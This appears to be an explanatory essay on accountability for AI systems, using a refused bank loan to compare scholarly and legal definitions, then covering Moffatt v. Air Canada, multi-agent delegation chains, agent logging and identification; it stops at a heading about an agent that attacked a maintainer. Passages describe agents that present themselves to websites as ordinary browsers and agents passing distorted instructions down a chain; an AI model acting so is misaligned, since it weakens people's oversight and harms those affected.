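# Accountability for AI systems: what it means, how it can be assessed and what must be disclosed

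## What does it mean to be accountable for a task given to an AI system?

Accountability is a relation between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), written with the institutions of the European Union in mind, traces the word to bookkeeping in Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. The relation has since reversed, and citizens now call those who govern them to account.

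AI makes accountability harder because organisations now give software judgements that staff used to make, and software cannot be held accountable for them.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system, bought from an outside supplier, to assess loan applicants. The system gives one applicant a low score, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know why, and whether the refusal was fair. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives deciding who gets a bank loan as its first example of a task for AI, and *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists credit scoring among the highly sensitive uses of AI already in everyday life.

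### The parts of the relation

Bovens briefly defines accountability as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". The full definition has seven elements, and the loan case must contain all of them to count as accountability. The bank and the applicant must be related as actor and forum. The bank must be obliged, not merely willing, to come forward. It must explain and justify its own conduct, which here means how it assessed this woman rather than how banks assess people in general. She must be able to ask questions and pass judgement on what the bank tells her, and the bank must be open to consequences.

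The definition comes from European public administration but is now also used in computer science. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) attributes its popularity there to Maranke Wieringa, who adopted it in a 2020 literature review. Nguyen and colleagues still build on it in 2026.

Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. The bank explains the refusal by telling the applicant what led to it, such as a short credit history and a score below the cut-off. It justifies the refusal by giving reasons why it is right to turn people down on those grounds. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people can supervise AI systems that act with little human involvement, adds another kind of reply, the excuse. A justification denies that the conduct was faulty, whereas an excuse admits the fault but rejects the blame. The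 bank might concede that the score was wrong but point out that a credit bureau had sent it someone else's record. The bank is open to blame only if it can neither justify nor excuse what it did, so an actor can owe an answer for a decision without being to blame for it.

Scholars disagree most about the last element. Some would say that reporting, debate and perhaps a verdict are enough. Bovens argues that there must also be the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, because otherwise the account is only information that commits nobody to anything. However, he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without any power to punish, and because a forum may also approve of what it hears and reward it. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave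 parliament to apply the pressure. This matters a good deal to the applicant, because she can do little to a bank on her own except complain or go elsewhere, but her complaint may reach someone who can do more.

### Who hands over the task, and who may ask about it

The Bovens definition starts with an actor that already has conduct to explain, while *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) starts earlier, with delegation. A principal gives a task to an actor, which acts on the principal's behalf and must justify its conduct to a forum that supervises, questions and judges it. In this model, accountability counterbalances delegation because when a principal gives away power over a task, someone needs to hear what was done with it.

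The bank's shareholders delegate the business to directors, the directors delegate lending to a credit department, and the department delegates scoring to the AI system. Bovens describes a similar chain in parliamentary government, where power passes from voters to members of parliament to ministers to civil servants, and accounts pass back in the other direction. Everyone in the middle is an actor for the link above and a forum for the link below. The bank's chain is unusual because its last link is software, so the credit department must answer to the directors for a score that nobody in the department worked out. Whether software could itself be an actor is disputed.

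The applicant is not in this chain and delegated nothing, yet she has the most pressing reason to ask for an account. The principal and the forum therefore cannot always be the same party. Novelli and colleagues treat them as one for simplicity and say that their argument does not depend on this, though it fits a little awkwardly with their own loan example, in which the bank answers to a customer. They add that where the two differ, the principal typically sets the rules of the accountability mechanism and the forum only implements them. Courts are the clearest example of a forum that is not a principal, since a judge has not asked the defendant to do anything on the court's behalf. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) points out that in medicine the roles often belong to different organisations. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic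 Society*, would also include in the forum people who speak for those harmed, such as lawyers and advocacy groups, and outside observers, such as journalists.

The kind of accountability determines who chooses the standard. In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) compares a realtor with a defendant. The realtor owes his client a full account of what he has done, and she can judge him by whatever standard she likes and dismiss him if she is dissatisfied. The defendant faces a tribunal that applies a norm set beforehand, so he is accountable to the law. The bank's directors are in the client's position. They may ask the credit department about profits, speed or anything else, and may scrap the system simply because they no longer like it. The applicant is closer to someone bringing a case. She needs to identify a norm that the bank has broken, such as a ban on discrimination,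 and disliking its lending policy is not enough.

One system can therefore satisfy one forum and fail another. A model that predicts defaults well will please the directors but may still treat some group of applicants unlawfully.

Waldron also holds that the realtor may not leave his client to find out for herself what he has done. He has to give her the information, as far as possible in a form she can follow. The loan applicant would benefit from the same duty, but Waldron derives it from the fact that the realtor is acting on the client's behalf, and the bank was acting on its own. The applicant therefore has a right to an intelligible explanation only if some rule gives her one.

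### What goes missing without each condition

Novelli and colleagues hold that accountability requires recognised authority, interrogation and limits on power. Removing these from the loan case one at a time shows most simply what each contributes.

Suppose the bank writes the applicant a long, candid letter explaining its decision, and would happily reply if she wrote again, but does not accept that she has any right to ask. The explanation is then a favour, and if a new manager stops sending such letters next month, she will have no ground for complaint. Novelli and colleagues call this "grace-and-favor reporting", a phrase they borrow from the political scientist Richard Mulgan. In their model, recognition means that the principal grants the actor authority to act and the actor accepts that the forum will call on it to answer. Recognition must also cover the standards used to judge the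 actor. A bank that accepts the applicant's right to ask but rejects equal treatment as a test of its lending will answer a different question from the one she asked.

Suppose the bank fully accepts the duty but discharges it with a form letter telling her that her score fell below the cut-off, and nobody takes questions. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *responsibility and automated decision making* (2023), contrasts this situation with that of someone who suspects a human adviser of bias and can at least ask for the adviser's reasons. The form letter removes outside scrutiny. The bank may have examined its own model carefully and found it fair, and it may even be right, but it has answered only to its own conscience. Novelli and colleagues class that as moral responsibility and write that being accountable only to oneself is not being accountable at all.

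Kun describes a similar case in Houston, where the school district rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings to decide on dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. The teachers won in court, and the district stopped using the algorithm about ten years after introducing it. The case adds a practical requirement to the philosophical one, which is that the actor being interrogated must have the answers. An organisation that buys closed software may not have them, however willing it is to answer.

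The remaining condition is that the actor's power is limited. Suppose the bank recognises the applicant's claim and answers all her questions, but nobody outside the bank can check how it uses the system or influence what it does next. She learns that the model marked her down for her postcode. The bank agrees that this was unfortunate but continues as before, and its power over her is unchanged. For Novelli and colleagues, this condition lets a forum monitor an actor and evaluate the results, so that the actor cannot use its delegated powers as it pleases.

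Kun and Waldron disagree about how far accountability has to involve punishment. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Waldron objects to treating accountability as inherently punitive, since the realtor owes his client an account whenever she asks, even if she trusts him fully and has no thought of dismissing him. This seems right about when an account is due, but the client can still dismiss him, and both of them know it. The loan applicant has no comparable power over the bank. She needs a regulator or a court to use such power on her behalf, and if neither will, she can only rely on the bank to explain its decision voluntarily.

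### The seven features and the four goals

The conditions determine whether there is any accountability. Novelli and colleagues use seven features to describe a particular case, each answering a question. They illustrate the features with their own example of a bank loan, and the table describes the applicant's case in the same way.

| Feature | Question | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Lending, with an AI system scoring the applications |
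| Range | About what? | The assessment of creditworthiness and the model behind it |
| Actor | Who? | The bank that uses the system |
| Forum | To whom? | The applicant |
| Standard | According to what? | Equal treatment, which discriminatory data would breach |
| Process | How? | Her request for an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | Possibly a revision of the decision |

Changing one row tends to change the others. If a financial regulator takes the applicant's place, the range grows from one refusal to every decision the system has contributed to, the process becomes an audit, and the implications may include a fine or an order to suspend the system. Context therefore comes first, because nobody can say who is accountable to whom, and for what, until it is clear what the system is for.

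Range is hard to determine because an AI system passes through design, development and deployment, and different people usually do the work at each stage. Somebody chose which data to use, somebody else trained and tested the model, and the bank now runs it and should monitor it. If the applicant's complaint is about the data, the bank has to answer to her for a choice that its supplier made.

Deciding what standard a system should meet is harder still, because it can be judged at several levels. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes three for a credit-risk score. The score alone can be judged by whether it reflects the borrower's risk of default, perhaps equally well across demographic groups. Its use by loan officers and applicants can be judged by whether it works in the administration of lending and whether the lender could defend it in litigation. Credit as a whole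 can be judged by whether the distribution of risk is morally appropriate. Kroll stresses that even when a system follows its rules perfectly, those rules may not be the right ones. A bank could show that its prediction about an applicant was accurate and still not answer her objection, if she objects that people from her part of town have always paid more for credit and have defaulted more often as a result.

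Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals that an accountability regime may serve:

- Compliance binds the actor to legal, ethical and technical standards, so that the bank has to build or buy a system that meets them.
- Report makes the actor keep and pass on a record of its conduct, so that the bank can tell the applicant what data and reasoning lay behind the refusal.
- Oversight lets the forum gather evidence and evaluate the conduct, as when an auditor runs old applications through the model.
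- Enforcement attaches consequences to the findings, such as compensation or a penalty.

Lawmakers seldom give all four goals equal weight. Rules that aim to prevent harm rely mostly on compliance and advance checks, while rules for what happens after harm rely mostly on report and enforcement. According to Novelli and colleagues, a regime that lacks one of the goals still counts, but as a surrogate for full accountability. How good a surrogate it is depends on who is seeking accountability. Under a law concerned only with compliance, a fully certified system could reject the applicant and nobody would have to tell her why.

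### Responsibility and liability

People use accountability, responsibility and liability almost interchangeably, and researchers are not much more careful. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications built on large language models, criticizes the literature for treating accountability as the same thing as transparency, explainability or liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes a similar tendency to treat responsibility and liability as the same.

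In the loan case, responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different parties. Suppose an engineer at the supplier carelessly trained the scoring model on old lending decisions that discriminated against people from certain districts, and the applicant lives in one of them. The engineer is responsible because that carelessness led to the refusal, but the applicant has never heard of the engineer and can't demand anything from them. The bank is accountable because it refused the loan and has to justify the refusal to her, even though it had no part in the training. If the law puts the cost of such defects on whoever supplied the product, the supplier is liable.

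In real cases the three often fall on the same party. Cooper and colleagues think that being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor. Blame is not necessary, though, because a person or organisation may also have to answer for a harm because they are wealthy, hold a senior position or are simply able to explain what happened. Novelli and colleagues observe that someone can also be morally responsible without being accountable to anyone in particular. The engineer is in this position as long as nobody looks into the training data.

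Managers make a similar distinction with a RACI chart, a planning tool that sorts the people around a task into those who are responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. According to Kacianka and Pretschner, several people may be responsible for carrying out the task, but only one can be accountable, which means answering for it. At the bank, a team of analysts might run the scoring system while the head of lending answers for the results.

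The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of principles for AI, draws roughly the same distinctions between liability, responsibility and accountability. Liability refers to adverse legal implications, and responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Accountability is an expectation that guides conduct and allows those involved to explain the reasons for their decisions. The OECD does not specify a forum to which actors must answer, which is one of several differences between official and scholarly definitions.

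If the supplier quietly paid the applicant a settlement, it would have met its liability, but she still would not know why the bank turned her down. The bank would also use the same model on the next applicant from her district. Chaturvedi and colleagues call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". Transparency can also fall short of accountability, since the bank could publish detailed documentation of its model and never reply to applicants' letters.

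"Accountable AI" and "the accountability of AI" normally mean that people and organisations answer for the software, not that the software itself gives the account. The OECD addresses its principle to the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI systems, and in Kun's version a forum questions a responsible party about the AI. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) favours AI systems that can themselves give and demand accounts, but concedes that existing work on ethical AI and its oversight treats them mainly as objects of accountability, things whose behaviour somebody else must track, justify or restrain. The usual reason, given by Nguyen and colleagues, is that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and it feels no remorse. The bank's system may well be able to produce a fluent explanation of why the applicant didn't get her loan, but someone at the bank still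 has to stand behind that explanation, take her questions about it, and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

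## Why do laws and researchers define accountability differently?

The European Union's rules and guidelines on data and AI include a duty to be able to demonstrate compliance and a checklist to work through under the name of accountability. The AI Act does not define the term. The research literature describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Much of the difference depends on whether accountability means how an organisation behaves or what somebody else can make it do.

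### Virtue and mechanism

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An organisation has the virtue if it is open, fair and responsive, and willing to answer for what it does. The mechanism is an arrangement for calling someone to account, described in the 2007 definition as a relation between actor and forum, and an organisation can be subject to it regardless of how it behaves. Bovens associates the virtue sense particularly with American academic and political writing, and the mechanism sense with British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholars.

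A bank can show accountability as a virtue without being subject to accountability as a mechanism, and vice versa. A bank that volunteers a candid letter to every applicant it refuses shows the virtue. A secretive bank that a regulator forces to open its files is subject to the mechanism but shows little of the virtue. People who complain of an "accountability deficit" may therefore mean that the bank is behaving badly, or that the arrangements for controlling it have a gap, which can exist even while the bank behaves well. Bovens connects the two senses by treating mechanisms as a way of keeping officials virtuous. Evidence is needed to show whether mechanisms do this, and it is hard to collect if the same word covers both the cause and the effect.

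Accountability as a virtue is much harder to define, because people disagree about what good conduct is. In the 1930s and 1940s, Herman Finer argued that a civil servant's highest virtue was obedience to the government of the day, while Carl Friedrich wanted civil servants to respond to needs the public commonly felt. An official who carried out an unpopular order would meet Finer's standard but perhaps fail Friedrich's. Bovens concludes that a single standard for the virtue is very difficult, if not impossible, to find.

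Accountability can still be measured once someone has set the standards for one kind of organisation. The charity One World Trust did this for large transnational bodies, scoring 30 of them a year on transparency, participation, evaluation and complaint handling. Bovens thinks the same four dimensions could work for government departments, with different indicators.

Politicians have little reason to choose between the two senses, since the word is useful to them as it is. Bovens cites a survey that found "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 bills proposed in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. Most of those bills hardly used the word again and did not define it. Bovens also notes that French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent and do not separate accountability from responsibility. The OECD warns that the meanings of these terms vary across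 cultures and languages. That may have discouraged the drafters of EU law, which has to work in every official language, from defining accountability, though this is speculation.

Scholars also define accountability inconsistently. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin, introducing a handbook on accountability, complain that virtually every author produces a new definition. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, finds the same problem in debates about AI. Some writers treat accountability as a master virtue, more or less the same as being morally justifiable, while others treat it only as a check that an algorithm complies with existing law. They rarely make this difference explicit, so they often talk past each other.

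### The definitions in use

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside advisers, made accountability the last of seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The requirement calls for mechanisms "to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems and their outcomes", which is circular because it explains accountability by using the same word. A year later, the group turned the guidelines into a checklist for developers and deployers after a trial with more than 350 stakeholders, according to the Commission's page for the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

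The checklist, *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), contains both of Bovens's senses. Its questions are about mechanisms, and organisations have to state whether independent third parties can audit the system, whether outsiders can report risks or biases, and whether people it may harm have a means of redress. In the glossary, however, accountable people "must be able to explain their aims, motivations, and reasons", and one example is of technology firms that stay out of facial recognition although no law forbids it. This example can only illustrate the virtue, because nobody called those firms to account. Novelli and colleagues similarly observe that the expert group uses accountability both for the principle that an organisation should meet the other requirements and for a set of practices such as audit, risk management and redress.

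Article 5(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes whoever controls the processing of personal data "responsible for" complying with principles such as fairness and accuracy, and requires them to "be able to demonstrate compliance". This definition falls between the two senses. It sets a standard for the controller's own conduct, but it also implies that the controller must demonstrate compliance to someone. The article doesn't say to whom, but other articles give powers to regulators, who fill that role.

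Novelli and colleagues, writing while the AI Act was still a draft, found that it relied on accountability without defining it, and held providers and deployers accountable in different ways depending on how risky their system was. They worry that a vague definition hides a political choice about what kind of accountability to enforce, but they think this happens mainly where regulation is undeveloped. The final Act does not define accountability either, but this may matter less than it seems to, because a statute that spells out who must keep which records can work without a general definition.

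The OECD principle makes organisations and individuals accountable for the "proper functioning" of AI systems. They can show this by documenting key decisions, or by conducting or allowing audits "where justified". The principle treats accountability mostly as a virtue, because it sets an expectation about conduct. Its requirement to keep systems traceable enough to allow "responses to inquiry" includes a small element of accountability as a mechanism, because someone must make the inquiry.

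Researchers tend to define accountability differently from laws. Wieringa's 2020 definition adapts Bovens's to AI. According to the summary in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), an AI system has several actors, including decision-makers, developers and users, with an "obligation to explain and justify their use, design, or decisions". Different forums may call them to account for the whole system or for one part, such as the code.

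Cooper and colleagues take from Bovens four questions that any accountability scheme must answer: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They use moral philosophy to help answer them. They argue that people harmed by someone's blameworthy action almost always deserve a place in the forum, with the power to demand explanations, whether or not an institution has given them that place.

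*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides accountability into responsibility, auditability and redressability. Responsibility establishes who answers to whom, auditability requires evidence that lets others check a decision against set criteria, and redressability requires a remedy when things go wrong. The paper contrasts this with accountability under the GDPR, where a controller takes responsibility for compliance and holds evidence of it. The GDPR sense roughly covers responsibility and auditability but leaves out redressability.

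Chaturvedi and colleagues define accountability for applications built on large language models as the "structured capacity of a sociotechnical system" to identify responsible actors, make them justify their choices, keep outputs traceable, and enable oversight, correction and redress. A sociotechnical system here means the software and the people and institutions around it. They present Bovens's relation as their starting point, but their own definition describes a capacity and names no forum. They name forums elsewhere, including regulators and the people affected.

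The definitions also differ on timing. For Bovens, accountability is retrospective: an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards. He regards consulting people beforehand as participation, which is valuable but different. The expert group wants mechanisms before and after a system is developed and used. Bovens concedes that the distinction is not sharp in practice, because the prospect of having to answer later can prevent misconduct now. But an organisation could complete every advance check in the European guidelines before it had done anything that a forum could judge under Bovens's definition.

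### One system, several verdicts

Suppose the bank has fully documented its loan-scoring system, including where the data came from, how it tested the model, who approved it and how the system reached every score. A regulator can inspect the files, question the bank and fine it. But refused applicants cannot complain or have a decision reviewed. The table applies each definition to this bank.

| Definition | Virtue or mechanism? | Is the bank accountable? |
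|---|---|---|
| ALTAI, glossary | Virtue | Yes, it can explain its reasons |
| ALTAI, checklist | Mechanism | Not fully, as it offers no redress |
| GDPR, Article 5(2) | Between the two | Yes, if the files show compliance |
| AI Act | No definition | Depends on the specific duties |
| OECD principle | Mostly virtue | Probably |
| Wieringa | Mechanism | To the regulator, but not to applicants |
| Cooper and colleagues | Mechanism, with moral blame | Not to applicants it has wronged |
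| Xia and colleagues | Mechanism | In two parts out of three |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Mostly mechanism | No, for lack of redress |

The bank does best under definitions that describe what it must be ready to show, and worst under those that describe what other people must be able to do. This split does not exactly match the one between virtue and mechanism, since One World Trust measures accountability as a virtue but would still mark the bank down for having no complaints procedure. The table also does not show whether the bank is acting lawfully. A bank that satisfied Article 5(2) could still break another rule that entitles applicants to challenge a decision.

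People who agree on the mechanism sense can still reach opposite verdicts if they have different forums in mind. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which one study found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise its work but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders were right about the first relationship, and its critics were right about the second.

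### How far agreement has come

The best evidence that researchers are converging on a definition comes from a review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, published in August 2026. Among the studies they reviewed that define accountability explicitly, the dominant definition was the relation between actor and forum. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed work in English on large language models, published between January 2022 and March 2026, and narrowed 4,512 records to 122 studies. Of these, 39 were conceptual papers or surveys, 33 described technical mechanisms, 28 were empirical case studies and 22 dealt with regulation or governance. They analysed 12 laws, standards and other official documents separately.

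However, their data extraction form had no separate field for the kind of definition a study used, a limitation they acknowledge, so readers can't tell from the review how many studies define the term or how many of those follow Bovens. The form did ask reviewers to record actors and forums, and reviewers who are looking for forums are more likely to find them.

Many studies may not define accountability. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Kempton and others, which found that "almost one out of two" papers it examined used the term without defining it. If that also held for the 122 studies, which is only a guess, the agreement would be among the roughly sixty that define it.

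A review of 67 articles by Nguyen and colleagues has a similar difficulty, because the literature's fit with Bovens's definition results partly from how they sorted their findings. They used six headings (trigger, entity, situation, forum, criteria and sanctions) that the British scholars Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein proposed in 1987. They chose these headings partly because the headings capture the main parts of Bovens's definition.

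The actor-and-forum relation is probably the most common definition among researchers who offer one, but how common it is remains unknown. Lawmakers have not adopted it. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that the AI Act, the main American and international standards for managing AI, and the guidance for particular sectors agree that duties should apply before, during and after deployment. These texts agree less on what accountability is.

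### Whether one definition can fit every sector

Research on medical AI gives some reason to doubt that a single definition of accountability would be useful. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* surveys this research and finds that the meaning of accountability depends on a person's expertise and field. Engineers claim to provide it through tools as different as blockchains, which store records across many computers, and federated learning, which trains a model without pooling patients' data. Their claims also rest on different ideas, such as data security, traceability and human oversight, none of which is the same as having to answer to someone.

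The same paper proposes "joint accountability", in which a doctor who follows an AI recommendation and the system's developers account for the decision together. The doctor depends on the developers for information that the doctor cannot produce alone, and the developers depend on the doctor to use the system sensibly. Joint accountability is partly meant to stop each from making a scapegoat of the other. It conflicts with the managers' rule that only one person can be accountable for a task. That rule may suit a bank that puts its head of lending in charge, but in a hospital it may require a doctor to account for software that the doctor could not examine.

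Sectors can define accountability as a relation with the same parts but differ in who or what fills them. Chaturvedi and colleagues apply this idea to medicine, finance and public administration. In each, a named professional (a clinician, a credit officer or a civil servant) reviews the AI's output, and the person affected can contest the result. Patients do so through the hospital's clinical governance, borrowers under consumer-finance rules that require specific reasons for a refusal, and citizens through an administrative challenge. The healthcare paper on joint accountability fits the same pattern, building on Bovens and on Novelli and colleagues but changing how many actors answer together.

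This reply is persuasive about the structure, although Chaturvedi and colleagues describe their scheme as a synthesis that nobody has yet validated. The reply does less to settle disputes. Lechterman argues that a theory of accountability can help verify compliance with standards but cannot determine what the standards should be.

Some scholars also reject the shared structure. O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) argue that Bovens's forum makes accountability too narrow. They propose two further settings, the agora and the bazaar. The bazaar covers accountability that arises from everyday exchanges between people. A definition based on a forum tends to overlook the accounts that colleagues or customers informally demand of each other, which may matter a good deal inside a company that uses AI.

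AI agents are a more immediate problem for the shared structure. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, as a credit officer might read a memo before refusing a loan. An agent may complete an action before there is anything to review. In that case, they write, the organisation would have to replace review with advance authorisation and limits on what the agent may do, and it would need to be able to interrupt the agent or reverse its actions.

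## Who answers when an AI system did the work?

The refused loan applicant knew which bank to complain to. Other people harmed by AI systems may find that each company involved blames another, or may be unable to tell who was running the system. Researchers call it an accountability gap when harm occurs and no forum can make anyone answer for it. These gaps, and most of the excuses that go with them, existed long before AI agents.

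### Four barriers from 1996

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability for software: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers in 2022 and concluded that machine learning had strengthened all four.

"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that nobody can say whose contribution did the damage. Even with ordinary software, no single person makes all the decisions, different teams write different parts, and the product runs on other companies' code and hardware. Machine learning adds the people who framed the problem, chose the data, trained the candidate models, picked one and monitored it in use. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained, which has many contributors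 of its own. A bias in the data may grow at each later stage, and a borrower who is refused a loan has no way of telling where it came from.

Nissenbaum complained that the industry treated bugs as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. This excuse has become more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94 percent of the time, as its developers expected. When it misses a tumour, the developers can truthfully say that some misses were inevitable, but somebody still decided that the error rate was low enough to put the detector into use.

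People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the harm but has no intent. A subtler version blames the mathematics. When critics found bias in a risk-assessment tool made by the company Northpointe, it replied that different measures of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one on which its tool showed no bias. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can alternate between two excuses. If a victim won't accept that the model is performing to specification, the developer can call the individual error a bug, and if that fails, return to the first excuse.

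Ownership without liability is the simplest of the four. Companies claim strong property rights in their software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. Some also refuse independent audits, saying the system is a trade secret.

Cooper and colleagues attribute the barriers to the way companies make and sell software, not to software itself. For example, they cite the many computer scientists who treated discrimination by their models as a fault and developed methods to reduce it, rather than dismissing it as a bug or an unavoidable property of machine learning. They also recommend strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it without anyone having to prove fault. This would settle who pays when many people contributed to a harm, but it would not provide an explanation of how the harm happened.

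Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. Cooper and colleagues call this using the human user as a scapegoat, and cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. A credit officer is in this position if they must approve hundreds of scores a day without the time to check them or the authority to change the model. An outsider may not notice the gap in accountability, because the bank can name the officer as the person responsible.

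### Air Canada and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to blame its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot suggested that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. It also linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this advice. Air Canada's staff later told him that the airline did not allow retroactive applications.

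Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. According to the legal commentary *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate.

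The tribunal did not need to find out why the chatbot produced its answer or who had built it. If an outside supplier was at fault, Air Canada could take that up with the supplier. The number of people and companies behind the chatbot did not affect Moffatt's claim, because one company had offered it to him under its own name. The decision involved only a few hundred dollars and does not bind other courts, but it shows that an easy case requires little new law. Cases are harder when several companies share control of a system, and harder still when no company's name is on it.

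### What each party can know and control

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with an AI agent that collects an applicant's documents, looks up her credit record, decides on her application and sends her the letter. One company trained the underlying model, and another built the agent around it. The bank deploys the agent, and a credit officer starts it on each application. The agent passes the record search to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that may belong to yet another company.

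| Party | Can usually know | Can usually control |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained and tested the model | The model and the terms for using it |
| Application developer | The instructions, tools and safeguards around the model | Those, and often the choice of model |
| Deployer (the bank) | What the agent is for and whom it affects | Permissions, approval steps and whether to use it |
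| User (the credit officer) | The request and whatever the agent displays | The request, and sometimes a stop button |
| Supplier of the sub-agent | The subtask it receives | How the sub-agent carries it out |

The best evidence about real products is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It describes an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. Neither can fully see or control what the other contributed, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. Control over ChatGPT Agent is more concentrated, because OpenAI supplies both the model and the software around it.

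Users often have little control once an agent has started. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but found none for four others that act autonomously. Ten agents gave detailed records of their actions and reasoning, while 12 offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had reached a limit. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents. Only four developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may have controls that their developers have not described.

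Suppose the sub-agent retrieves another person's credit record and the bank refuses the loan. The bank's log may show which program fetched the record but not what prompted the search. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example of this problem in which one agent hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party tool to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's request. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, and describes tracing causes across several agents as a largely open problem.

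Long chains also distort instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without question. AI agents tend to have a wide zone of indifference. Each agent complies with any request that does not set off a safety filter and passes on its own version, so a small misunderstanding early in the chain can become a serious mistake by the end. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or refer them to a person.

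They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They would apply these more strictly to irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider. The proposal works only if a person or company is answerable for each agent, because the agent itself has nothing to pay with.

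Srinivasan (2026) argues that the law does not yet suit such chains. Liability rules are written for one developer, one deployer and one user, whereas companies now combine agents from several providers. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. That rules out the defence Air Canada tried, but a victim still has to work out which of several companies to sue. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before courts have to improvise rules.

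### Finding out whose agent it is

Unlike everyone in the bank's chain, a stranger who meets an agent online has no contract with anyone else involved and may not realise that they are dealing with one. For 21 of the 30 products in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Only seven published stable details that websites could use to identify the agent, and six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from.

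Companies disagree about whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching a page works just like a human assistant. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone harmed by a human assistant on an errand can hold that person responsible.

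A website can tell from ChatGPT Agent's signature that a request came from OpenAI's product, but not which customer sent it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes credentials that would link each agent to an accountable human owner. In its example, Alice is responsible for an agent because she owns it, and she issues it an unforgeable permission to trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

A registry of agents would be harder to run than a registry of cars. According to AI Frontiers, an identification scheme has to handle agents that can be copied, split or merged, and that may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. It should also collect as little personal data as possible. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would have the national standards institute find or develop open protocols for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine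 (2026) reports that certification under the bill would create a presumption of compliance, which an opponent could rebut.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

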